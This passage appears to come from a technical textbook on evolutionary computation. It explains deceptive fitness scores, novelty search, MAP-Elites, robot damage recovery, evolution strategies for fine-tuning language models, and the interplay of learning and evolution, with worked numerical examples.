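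Bodies can evolve along with their controllers. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, each with its own network of sensors, neurons and muscles. Populations usually had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Selecting for speed produced paddlers and snakelike swimmers in water, and creatures that crawled, hopped or rocked forward on land. Each population tended to converge on one way of moving, so Sims ran many separate evolutions to get this variety. The creatures also evolved to exploit any fault in the simulated physics.

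### When a better score leads to a dead end

Selection relies on the assumption that agents with better scores are closer to a solution. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 10 metres away, behind a wall, and its fitness is 20 minus its final distance from the goal. A robot that never moves scores 10, and one that drives into a dead end 2 metres from the goal scores 18. The only open route first leads to a point 15 metres from the goal, so a robot that has learned the first half of that route scores 5. Selection will discard it and fill the population with robots that drive into the dead end.

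A score like this is called deceptive. Walking can have the same problem if fitness is the distance covered, because a two-legged robot that falls forwards as far as it can may outscore one that is beginning to step. A GA can get past a short stretch of lower scores, because a single mutation may skip over it. It is unlikely to get past a long stretch, because many successive mutants would have to survive selection despite their lower scores.

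In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used NEAT to evolve a controller for a robot in a simulated maze with several dead ends near the goal. They based fitness on the robot's final distance from the goal. Only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that reached it, which was no better than the 4 of 40 that succeeded when they assigned fitness at random.

### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, removes the goal from selection altogether and rewards agents for doing something new. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that records what an agent did. In the maze, it is the robot's final position. After each generation, the algorithm compares every agent's description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier agents. Its novelty is the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

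novelty = (distance₁ + distance₂ + … + distance_k) / k

With k = 3, a robot that stops at a crowded wall, 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours, gets a novelty of 2. A robot that reaches an empty corner, 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours, gets a novelty of 12. The most novel agents become parents, and some join the archive. Lehman and Stanley added every agent above a novelty threshold. The algorithm also checks whether each agent has reached the goal, and is otherwise the same as before.

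The archive keeps the search from repeatedly returning to places it has already explored. The first robots to reach a dead end get a high novelty score, but once the area is crowded, robots that go there score low. Robots that go somewhere else then score higher, even if they end up further from the goal. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

Those networks had only about 33 connections on average. Such and colleagues repeated the test using networks with over four million weights. In their version, the Image Hard Maze, the network's input is an 84 by 84 pixel image of the whole maze from above. They used the GA described above, with 20,000 networks and 61 parents, but selected networks by their average distance to their 25 nearest neighbours instead of by fitness. Each agent had a 1% chance of entering the archive. The modified GA found the goal. The same GA with ordinary fitness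 got stuck in a dead end, and ES did even worse.

Two RL methods, DQN and A2C, also failed, even though they received a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. This extra feedback was as deceptive as the final score. Both methods used only their standard ways of exploring, so their failure does not show that RL cannot solve such mazes. Such and colleagues say better exploration might have let DQN and A2C match novelty search.

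### Keeping the best agent of each type

Novelty search selects agents without regard to how well they perform. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail MAP-Elites, which searches for agents that are both varied and good. Such methods are called quality-diversity algorithms.

In MAP-Elites, the designer again chooses a behaviour description but divides it into a grid. For the pole controller, the two dimensions could be how far the cart travels and how often it changes direction. With ten ranges for each, the grid has 100 cells. The algorithm starts with random controllers, measures each one's behaviour and fitness, and puts it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates a copy of its controller and tests the copy. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a less fit controller, the algorithm stores the copy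 there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

A controller therefore competes only with others of its own type. One that swings the cart widely and lasts 200 steps keeps its cell, even if another that barely moves the cart lasts all 500. This can also help with deceptive scores, because a poor agent of an unusual type may eventually lead to a much better one. A mutated copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so improving one type can help improve another. Some cells may stay empty because no agent can behave that way, or because the search has not found one that does.

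The same method can evolve things other than agents. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) used quality-diversity search to find varied, difficult terrain for testing a walking controller, and *DéjàQ* (2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve training problems for a language model.

### A robot that recovers from damage

A collection of different solutions is useful when circumstances change. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues built one for a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 36 numbers. They grouped gaits into 5⁶ = 15,625 cells by the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). They then searched millions of gaits in simulation and filled about 13,000 cells with the fastest gait they found for each.

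The researchers then damaged the real robot by shortening one leg, cutting the power to one, or removing one or two. Without any information about the damage, the robot began with the speeds the simulation had predicted for the undamaged body and tried a promising gait. If the gait was slower than predicted, the robot lowered its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then chose again, favouring gaits with high predicted speeds or uncertain predictions. It stopped when a gait's measured speed exceeded 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. For example, if the highest remaining prediction was 0.25 metres per second, a measured speed of 0.23 was enough.

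The robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute. A standard hand-designed gait moved the undamaged robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05. The gaits the robot found after damage typically reached 0.17 to 0.24, depending on the damage. With one leg missing, most gaits that had looked fast were useless, but the collection still contained some that hardly used that leg. A similar method let a robot arm drop a ball into a bin under 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

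Evolution took place before the damage. Afterwards, the robot used no further mutation and only searched among gaits that already worked in simulation. This restriction made a large difference. When the researchers applied a standard version of the same trial-and-error method directly to the 36 numbers, it found no working gait.

Variety does not always beat quality, however. A wide collection of skills may contain a gait that suits a damaged robot, but the gait also has to be good enough to use. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes URSA, a quality-diversity method that learns its collection of skills on a real four-legged robot. On the damaged robot, URSA did better than DayDreamer, an RL method, in every case except a failure of the back right leg, though this comparison used only two runs. The paper also compares URSA in simulation with DOMiNiC, a method that learns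 different skills but requires all of them to be nearly optimal. URSA did better when a joint in the upper leg failed, but DOMiNiC did better when whole legs failed.

### Signs of a failing search

Evolving populations can lose diversity quickly. In NEAT without species, most of the variety in network structure disappeared within ten generations. Family trees can be misleading as a measure of this loss, because a genetic algorithm with 20 parents per generation will, on average, have a population descended from a single agent after about 40 generations, even if all the agents are equally good. Comparing what the agents do is more useful. If nearly all of them go to the same place or use the same gait, selection has little to choose from. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) presents this collapse towards one best individual as the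 main contrast between traditional evolution and quality-diversity search.

An agent that wins by luck scores much lower when it plays again. MAP-Elites is especially vulnerable to this because its basic version never retests the agent in a cell. One lucky episode can keep better agents out of that cell for the rest of the run, and a noisy behaviour measurement can put an agent in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) adapts quality-diversity search to noisy tasks. The agent finally chosen also needs a fresh test. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), a recent follow-up to the work on damaged robots, predicts how a gait will perform when the robot uses it repeatedly, then measures the chosen gait again in a separate period.

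In games, a score can also rise or fall because the opponents have changed. *DEI* (2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve programs that fight each other inside a computer's memory. Because the fitness measure changed during the search, the final evaluation used a fixed set of human-written opponents that had not appeared in the search.

**Stagnation** means that the best score has stopped rising. The search may be stuck, or the next improvement may just be rare. In the maze, fitness-based search changed little between 75,000 trials and the limit of 250,000. The Atari GA, in contrast, improved on every game when Such and colleagues ran it for six times as long. One useful check is to run the same algorithm with random fitness. If that does equally well, the score is not guiding the search, and a different score or more variety will probably help more than a longer run. NEAT responds to stagnation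 by preventing a species from reproducing once it has gone 15 generations without improving.

**Irrelevant variety** occurs when novelty stays high or the grid keeps filling up, but no agent gets better at the task. Lehman and Stanley produced this failure by removing two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then score as novel by wandering in slightly different directions through the empty space outside. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

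A more detailed behaviour description does not necessarily make novelty search worse. In the original maze, the search still worked when the description recorded 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last. It also worked when a coarse grid treated nearby end points as identical. But when the description included only the robot's distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and one equally far from the goal on the correct route then have the same description, so the second no longer counts as new.

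Choosing a good description therefore takes some knowledge of what a solution might require. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of success condition, fitness and behaviour description the main difficulty in designing such a search. Its method samples many fitness measures and descriptions instead of relying on an expert to pick the right ones.

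## Evolving agents by averaging random changes to their weights

Evolution strategies (ES) keep and update a single set of weights, called the parent. They test randomly altered copies of the parent, called candidates. Unlike a genetic algorithm, which makes progress by keeping its best agents, ES throw away every candidate after testing it.

### Where the update comes from

ES tries to raise the average fitness of its candidates, and the formula for the update follows from that aim. Take a policy with a single weight w. Each candidate has the weight

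v = w + σε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ sets the typical size of the changes. To get the average fitness, multiply the fitness F(v) of each possible value by the probability p(v) of drawing it, and add up the results.

Now suppose w rises slightly. The fitness of any particular v stays the same, but the bell curve slides to the right, so values above w become more likely and values below it less likely. For a bell curve, p(v) changes at the rate p(v) × (v − w)/σ². Since v − w equals σε, this is p(v) × ε/σ, and so

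slope of the average fitness = average of F(w + σε) × ε/σ

In a network with many weights, ε contains one random number for each weight, and the formula gives the slope for each weight separately. It does not need the derivative of F. ES estimates the average from n random candidates:

estimate = (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n) / (nσ)

new weights = old weights + step size × estimate

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that ES improves the average fitness of a cloud of candidates, so it follows a different gradient from finite differences. Finite differences is the usual numerical way of finding a slope, and it also works by nudging the weights and measuring how the fitness changes. Suppose one policy scores 100, but 99 in 100 of its altered copies score zero. Another scores 60, and so do all its copies. The average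 fitness is about 1 around the first policy and 60 around the second, so the second does better under ES. Qiu and colleagues summarise the 2017 paper's experiments with a network of nearly 167,000 weights, in which ES produced policies that were more robust to changes in their weights than policies trained with ordinary finite differences. The ES and finite-difference gradients become the same as σ shrinks towards zero.

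### One step by hand

Suppose a policy has two weights, x and y, and its fitness is

F = −(x − 1)² − (y − 2)²

The best possible policy is (1, 2), with a fitness of 0. The parent starts at (0, 0), with a fitness of −5. With a noise scale of 0.1, four perturbations give these candidates:

| Perturbation | Candidate | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −4.42 |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −5.62 |
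| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −5.22 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −4.82 |

To estimate the slope for x, multiply each fitness by the first number in its perturbation, add up the results and divide by nσ:

x: (−4.42 + 5.62 − 5.22 + 4.82) / (4 × 0.1) = 2

y: (−4.42 + 5.62 + 5.22 − 4.82) / (4 × 0.1) = 4

Calculus gives the same gradient, (2, 4). The match is exact because these four perturbations balance one another and the fitness function is quadratic. Random perturbations would give a noisier estimate.

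With a step size of 0.1, the parent moves to (0.2, 0.4), where its fitness is −3.20, much better than the best candidate's −4.42. The step has a better direction than any of the perturbations and is about three times as long.

### Comparing candidates fairly

The basic formula can give very inaccurate estimates with few candidates. Suppose ES had drawn only (1, 1) and (1, −1). The estimate for x would be (−4.42 − 5.22) / (2 × 0.1) = −48.2, which has the wrong sign and is 24 times too large. Both perturbations raise x and both fitness values are close to −5, so both terms make the estimate negative, even though raising x improves fitness. Such errors cancel out over many random draws, but that wastes a lot of trials.

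Salimans and colleagues therefore tested perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, and used the difference between the two scores:

estimate from one pair = ε × (F₊ − F₋) / (2σ)

In the example, the pair (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (1, 1) × 1.20/0.2 = (6, 6). The other pair gives (1, −1) × (−0.40)/0.2 = (−2, 2). Their average is (2, 4) again. Anything that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out, including the difficulty of the questions if both candidates answer the same ones. But each direction now takes two trials.

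Subtracting the average score of the batch removes most of the same offset without mirrored pairs. A program can then divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives each candidate a z-score. The four scores above become 1.34, −1.34, −0.45 and 0.45. Averaging the perturbations, weighted by these z-scores, gives about (0.45, 0.89), which points the same way as (2, 4) but has length 1. Multiplying all the rewards by a thousand would not change the z-scores, so the same step size can work for different tasks.

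However, steps based on z-scores do not shrink on their own as the parent approaches the best policy. A step size of 0.1 would take this parent from (0.95, 2) to (1.05, 2), which is just as far from the best policy on the other side. A smaller step size would fix this.

Salimans and colleagues used the candidates' ranks instead of their raw scores. If four candidates score 10, 11, 12 and 500, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the lucky 500 no longer dominates the update. They found that using ranks also made ES less likely to get stuck in a poor solution early in training.

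### Spreading the trials over many machines

ES uses random seeds to keep communication low, as the Atari GA did. Each machine has all the others' seeds and can rebuild their perturbations, so the machines only have to send each other their scores.

Salimans and colleagues had each machine create a large block of random numbers at the start and reuse random parts of it as perturbations. Even with 1,440 parallel workers, rebuilding the perturbations and adding them up took only a small fraction of the total time. Episodes of very different lengths were a bigger problem, since machines with short episodes had to wait for the rest. Capping episodes at twice the average length keeps the processors busy at least half the time.

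At two bytes per weight, a language model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, and 30 altered copies would take up 420. Qiu and colleagues avoid storing copies, and need extra memory for only one layer at a time. Their program goes through the model layer by layer, adding noise from a known seed directly to the weights. After the altered model has answered the training questions, the program regenerates the same noise and subtracts it. It also makes the final update layer by layer and seed by seed.

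The candidates always choose the most probable next token, so differences in their scores come only from their weights. Qiu and colleagues used z-scores but left out mirrored pairs, ranks and other refinements to see how well the plain algorithm worked. With 30 candidates per update and a noise scale of 0.001, the algorithm improved models with up to eight billion weights. Each update only requires running the model, so it doesn't need the extra memory that backpropagation does.

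### Improving when every candidate is worse

ES can improve only if some candidates score better than others, but none of them has to beat the parent. Salimans and colleagues also wrote that scores must differ, but they explained this as a need for perturbations that occasionally produce a better policy.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose the parent is at (0.95, 2), where its fitness is −0.0025, and the four perturbations are the same as before. The two candidates that raise x to 1.05 score −0.0125, and the two that lower it to 0.85 score −0.0325, so all four are worse than the parent. But the estimate is (0.1, 0), so a step size of 0.1 moves the parent to (0.96, 2), where its fitness rises to −0.0016.

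Each candidate's fitness has three parts:

candidate = parent (−0.0025) + slope (+0.01 or −0.01) + curvature (−0.02)

The curvature part is a penalty for moving away from a fitness peak. All four perturbations have the same length and this peak is equally steep in every direction, so each candidate loses the same 0.02. This puts all four below the parent but doesn't change their ranking, so comparing them still shows that x should rise.

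*How Evolution Strategies Can Train Better AI Models from Worse Candidates* (Cognizant AI Lab, 2026) reported in November that the same thing happens in language models. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes 500-update runs in which Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with seven billion weights, learned 4 × 4 Sudoku and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Each update used 30 candidates, which all attempted the same 800 problems. At first, a sizeable share of the candidates beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. The paper reports the same pattern in another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and in a 60,000-weight image classifier that started from random weights.

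In a large network, perturbations naturally have almost equal lengths, because each consists of billions of random numbers and the unusually large ones balance out the unusually small ones. With seven billion weights, the lengths typically differ by less than one part in 100,000. The penalty for distance is therefore similar for all candidates, although it can still vary if the fitness curves more steeply in some directions than in others.

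To check that losing candidates still contain useful information, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 random directions at nine noise scales. Directions that did relatively well at a small scale also tended to do relatively well at a large one, even where every candidate was worse than the parent. This relationship was weaker the further apart the two scales were. Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal update, made progress, but less than following the weighted average of all 30.

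The effect is strongest when every candidate faces the same large set of problems. With a small or changing set, some candidates beat the parent by luck. In either case, the number of winning candidates is a poor measure of progress. Scoring the parent too is safer and adds one trial to every 30.

### Choosing the noise scale

If the noise scale is too small, the candidates barely differ and their ranking is random. This happens even in language models that always choose the most probable token, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a few right answers wrong. If the scale is too large, the scores mostly reflect curvature and are a poor guide to the slope near the parent.

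Dailey and colleagues derive the best compromise for a simple model in which the fitness is a smooth quadratic with random noise added to each score:

best noise scale = (2s² / C)^(1/4)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. In the example with x and y, the curvature is 2 in both directions, so C is 8. If s is 0.01, the best noise scale is about 0.07. Quadrupling s doubles the best scale to about 0.14.

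The same model explains why losing candidates can be a sign of good settings. If r directions are equally curved and the slope is small, the average candidate at the best noise scale scores √r/2 standard deviations below the parent. This is 0.7 for two curved directions, so some candidates will still beat the parent, but it rises to 5 for 100 directions, where almost none will.

Reducing the noise until some candidates beat the parent again can therefore slow training. In the Sudoku experiments, noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced more candidates that beat the parent than a scale of 0.001 did, but the parent learned less.

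Engineers do not know s or C in advance, and both can change during training. They can run short trials at several noise scales and compare the parent's progress. Salimans and colleagues found no benefit from adjusting the scale during a run, so they kept it fixed. They also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, to stop them growing so large that the noise had little effect.

Sometimes the network's design needs changing. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to choose one action regardless of what was on the screen, so their scores gave little information. Salimans and colleagues added virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of example inputs. The networks then responded to small differences in the image and tried a wider range of actions.

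### Why 30 candidates can be enough

*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES is ineffective and unstable for language models because thirty random directions cover almost none of a space with seven billion dimensions. A random direction in such a space is almost at right angles to any useful one, so trying a few more hardly helps. *Hyper-ES* instead searches a much smaller space built from directions known to reduce the training error.

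Dailey and colleagues' analysis agrees about the angles. It splits each update into a useful part along the gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. With z-scores, a constant slope and no noise in the scores, their typical lengths are

useful part: α

sideways part: α × √((d − 1) / N)

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of candidates. For seven billion weights and 30 candidates, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

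But sideways movement lowers the score only if fitness curves downwards in those directions, and in a pre-trained language model most of them seem to be nearly flat. In the mathematical model, the expected loss from sideways movement is proportional to α²/N, where N is the number of candidates, while the expected gain is proportional to α and does not depend on N. Suppose the useful part of a step adds 1 point and the sideways part subtracts 6/N points. The step then loses 0.2 points with 5 candidates and gains 0.4 with 10, 0.8 with 30 and 0.98 with 300, so 30 candidates are enough for most of the possible gain.

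The experiments showed the same levelling off. Dailey and colleagues computed 30 separate updates for each of several population sizes, starting from saved stages of the Sudoku run. The average gain rose with population size and levelled off at around 30 candidates, even though larger populations kept making the update shorter.

However, the number 30 depends on the step size. In the same model, two steps with 15 candidates each and half the step size together have the same expected gain and loss as one step with 30 candidates, as long as the slope hardly changes between them. A run that fails with a small population may therefore work with smaller steps.

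Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, give a different explanation. They propose that fine-tuning depends on a few strongly curved directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. Many random changes to the weights then have a useful component in those directions, so a small sample will include some good ones.

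They tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, task and noise scale, they scored 240 perturbations and calculated how much the best of N perturbations would improve on the parent. The gain levelled off at around 30 to 40 perturbations for every model size.

The levelling off is weak evidence by itself, because the best of N random draws always rises more slowly as N grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 30 draws is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is only about 2.5 above it. It is more telling that the best of 30 still beat the parent in the largest model when the noise scale was small enough. If useful directions became rarer as models grew, this gain should have disappeared.

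*Neural Thickets* (2026) also finds many helpful changes close to a model's pre-trained weights, and it cites other evidence that fine-tuning needs few dimensions. In one study it describes, a model learned mathematical reasoning through updates to only 13 parameters.

Liang and colleagues' account relies on some candidates beating the parent, which Dailey and colleagues show is unnecessary. The two sets of results can still be consistent. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, candidates that beat the parent were also common at the start, and became rare only after the model had improved. Also, by the √r/2 rule, 100 curved directions would be enough to make every candidate lose to the parent, a tiny number compared with seven billion.

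Flat directions can still reduce reward late in a long run. Liang and colleagues found that training reward often rose, peaked and then fell, even though all the settings stayed the same. In their explanation, the strongly curved directions bring quick gains early on, while random movement builds up in the many weakly curved directions, where the pull back towards good weights is slow. The loss from this movement eventually exceeds the remaining gains. In a small simulation with 16 strongly and 112 weakly curved directions, larger populations reduced the late decline. They suggest stopping near the peak, or using more candidates, less noise or smaller steps as training goes on.

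Two candidates can be enough with the right scoring. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, investigated why some researchers had succeeded with a single mirrored pair while others seemed to need about 30 candidates. The runs that succeeded with one pair used a continuous reward, based on the probability the model gave to the correct text. The others scored answers as right or wrong, so candidates often tied. If two candidates each have a 90% chance of getting a question right, independently of each other, they will tie on that question 82% of the time. Using more questions makes ties less common.

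Z-scores create a second problem when there are only two candidates. The better one always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by one answer or by 50, so an almost meaningless difference moves the weights as far as a large one. When Cho and Han removed this normalisation, runs with two candidates and right-or-wrong rewards improved on school mathematics and on a question-classification task, where the normalised runs had collapsed or got worse. Cho and Han do not claim that two candidates are always enough.

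### Low-rank noise for larger populations

Some tasks benefit from far more than 30 candidates, but ordinary ES uses graphics processors (GPUs) inefficiently. A GPU works fastest when it loads a weight once and uses it in many calculations. If every candidate has its own version of every weight, the GPU spends much of its time loading weights.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solve this problem with EGGROLL, a version of ES with simpler perturbations. A layer of a neural network is mostly a matrix, a table of weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary ES draws 16.8 million random numbers per candidate. EGGROLL can draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and multiply them to fill the table. For example, row numbers (1, −2) and column numbers (0.5, 3) give

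| | 0.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 3 |
| **−2** | −1 | −6 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table has rank one. To get a higher rank, EGGROLL adds several such tables and rescales the sum.

Low rank saves time because the output of a layer splits into two parts:

output = W × input + σ × a × (b · input)

W is the parent's weight matrix, a has one number for each row, b has one number for each column, and b · input is a single number. The GPU can use the same W for every candidate and add a small correction for each one. At large population sizes, this makes EGGROLL about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES on models with billions of weights. EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware can run the unaltered model. The final update can have a rank higher than one because it averages many different tables.

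Sarkar and colleagues also worked out how the noise scale σ has to change as networks grow. A perturbation of d weights has a length of about σ√d, so with four times as many weights, σ has to halve to keep the length the same. They proved that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, higher-order effects of the fitness function can remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth functions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the fitness is smooth close to the parent. It describes the limit as networks grow, so it does not give a maximum noise scale for any particular model.

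To show what EGGROLL makes possible, the researchers trained a small language model with it from scratch, using only 8-bit integers. The model has no separate activation functions, the nonlinear steps that networks normally need between layers. Instead, it gets its nonlinearity from clipping numbers that fall outside the integer range. Across population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576, the lowest test loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text. A Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 3.58 when trained using backpropagation with the same number of layers and the same width.

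This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two models have different designs and use different number formats. The Transformer also used plain gradient descent instead of a more advanced optimiser. The largest EGGROLL run needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, although it fitted on a single GPU. Population size mattered here, since a population of two did much worse on the same data. Thirty candidates may be enough to adjust a pre-trained model, but that is no reason to expect thirty to be enough to train a language model from random weights.

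### What low rank changes, and a cheaper estimate

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that rank-one perturbations add very little noise to the estimates in wide layers, even though they can reach only a tiny part of the space of possible changes. For a matrix 4,096 weights wide and a locally constant slope, they raise the variance by 0.098% compared with ordinary ES.

The average update can also point in a different direction from the gradient. Kaya and Hashemi built a fitness function of four weights from cosine waves, with a peak at zero. With rank one and a noise scale of 1, the average update pushes the weights away from this peak along one direction, even though the average fitness of the candidates also peaks there. With rank two, the average update moves them back toward the peak.

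The example needs perturbations that are large compared with the waves. On any quadratic fitness function, including the one with x and y, the average EGGROLL update exactly equals the gradient at every rank and noise scale σ. For other smooth functions, when the noise is small, the extra error from low rank is roughly proportional to σ² divided by the rank. Halving the noise scale therefore reduces this error as much as quadrupling the rank.

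Kaya and Hashemi found little sign of the problem in language models. In small blocks of a 0.6-billion-weight model, the average update was almost parallel to the gradient from backpropagation at every rank they tested. Raising the rank from one to eight made each update 12 to 25% slower and did not consistently increase the reward. But raising the noise scale from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70 to 100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. It makes sense to tune the noise scale first and leave the rank at one.

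They also propose an estimate called LOO-ROLL ("LOO" stands for leave-one-out), which tests each direction once, where EGGROLL tests it twice as a mirrored pair. LOO-ROLL then subtracts the average score of the other candidates from each candidate's score. In the first worked example, the other three candidates average −5.22, so the candidate that scored −4.42 would count as 0.80 better. Before the scores are normalised, the average update is the same as EGGROLL's. For the same number of trials, LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions, which roughly halves the squared error of the update.

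Kaya and Hashemi compared the two methods in 14 settings, first with equal numbers of trials and updates, then with equal running time. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3 models of three sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set.

| Model and task | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL, equal time | Difference with equal trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, GSM8K | 38.1% | 63.0% | −4.8 points |
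| 8 billion weights, GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% | −1.1 points |
| 14 billion weights, GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% | −0.1 points |
| 14 billion weights, MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% | +0.6 points |

With equal trials, only the last difference was statistically significant. With equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 of the 14 settings (nine after correcting for multiple tests) and never significantly worse. The gains were large on mathematics problems but small or absent on Countdown.

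In the equal-trials comparison, LOO-ROLL used the saved trials to test more directions per update, which made each update more accurate but hardly improved the model. In the equal-time comparison, it used them for more updates. With the largest model on MATH-500, LOO-ROLL completed about 523 updates in roughly 29 hours, while EGGROLL completed 200. This fits the levelling off that Dailey and colleagues found. Once a population is large enough, spending the remaining time on more updates helps more than making each one more precise.

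## Combining evolution with learning during an agent's life

An evolved pole-balancing controller with fixed weights suits the pole it evolved with. If the pole's length changed every episode, an agent might do better to inherit a rough policy and adjust it while acting. Training such an agent takes an inner loop, in which the agent learns during its lifetime, and an outer loop, in which evolution scores each genome by how well its agent performs with that learning.

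Besides starting weights and a learning rate, the genome can hold a network structure or a whole learning rule. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) found that networks with evolved starting weights learned faster in both supervised learning and RL.

### What to inherit and what to learn

Suppose an agent lives for 1,000 steps and earns one point for each step on which it behaves correctly. If the environment never changes, an agent born with the right behaviour earns 1,000 points, while one that needs 100 steps to learn it earns 900.

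Suppose the right behaviour changes occasionally, and evolution needs ten generations to catch up. If a change comes every 1,000 generations, the inherited behaviour is right 99% of the time and scores 990 points on average. If a change comes every 50 generations, it is right only 80% of the time and scores 800, so the learner does better. The two score the same when a change comes every 100 generations. A longer learning period favours instinct.

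Learning has other drawbacks too. In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out that a learner may never have the experience it needs, may learn the wrong thing, or may damage itself while trying. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney adds that learning takes computing time. If each agent plays 100 learning episodes instead of one, the same amount of computing time tests only a hundredth as many genomes.

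Usually it is best for an agent to inherit some of its behavior and learn the rest during its life. For example, gravity is the same in every episode, so a pole-balancing controller can inherit the rule that it should push in the direction the pole leans. How hard it should push depends on the pole, so it can learn that.

### How learning turns a peak into a slope

Learning can also change the course of evolution, even when offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme example. An agent's network has 20 possible connections, each present or absent, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations is useful. An agent with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so selection has no fitness differences to act on until some agent gets all 20 right by chance.

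Hinton and Nowlan then let some genes leave the decision open. A gene could be right, wrong or open, with starting probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Each of the 1,000 agents in a generation had 1,000 guesses, and on each guess it set all its open connections at random. If it hit the right combination, it stopped and kept it. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its fitness:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − guesses needed / 1,000)

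An agent born with everything right had a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1.

A single wrong gene makes success impossible. The chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or about 3 in 1,000, so the first generation contains about three agents that could succeed. If one of them has ten open genes, it has to find one combination among 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Its chance of finding it in 1,000 tries is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Most of these agents have more open genes, typically about 13, which lowers the chance to 11%. Overall, a first generation has a little over a 40% chance of containing at least one success.

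The effect on selection shows in the average fitness of agents whose other genes are all right:

| Open genes | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | born right | 20 |

Without learning, only the last row would have higher fitness than the others. With learning, replacing an open gene with a right one raises fitness, because the agent succeeds sooner and more often. The isolated peak becomes the top of a slope that selection can climb. Genomes with a wrong gene still all have the same fitness, but crossover can combine two of them into one without wrong genes.

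The fitness gained by being born with more genes right shrinks as fewer genes are left open. An agent with five open genes needs only about 32 guesses, so being born with those genes right would raise its fitness by just 3%. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, after which about 55% of genes are right and 45% are open. A typical agent therefore still has to guess about nine connections in every life.

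### Does the learned skill become innate?

The Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, is the idea that a skill which ancestors had to learn can later become inborn through ordinary selection. Researchers often cite the 1987 simulation as a demonstration, but Fontanari and Santos (2017) object in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that it showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. For the skill to become innate, the open genes must also disappear.

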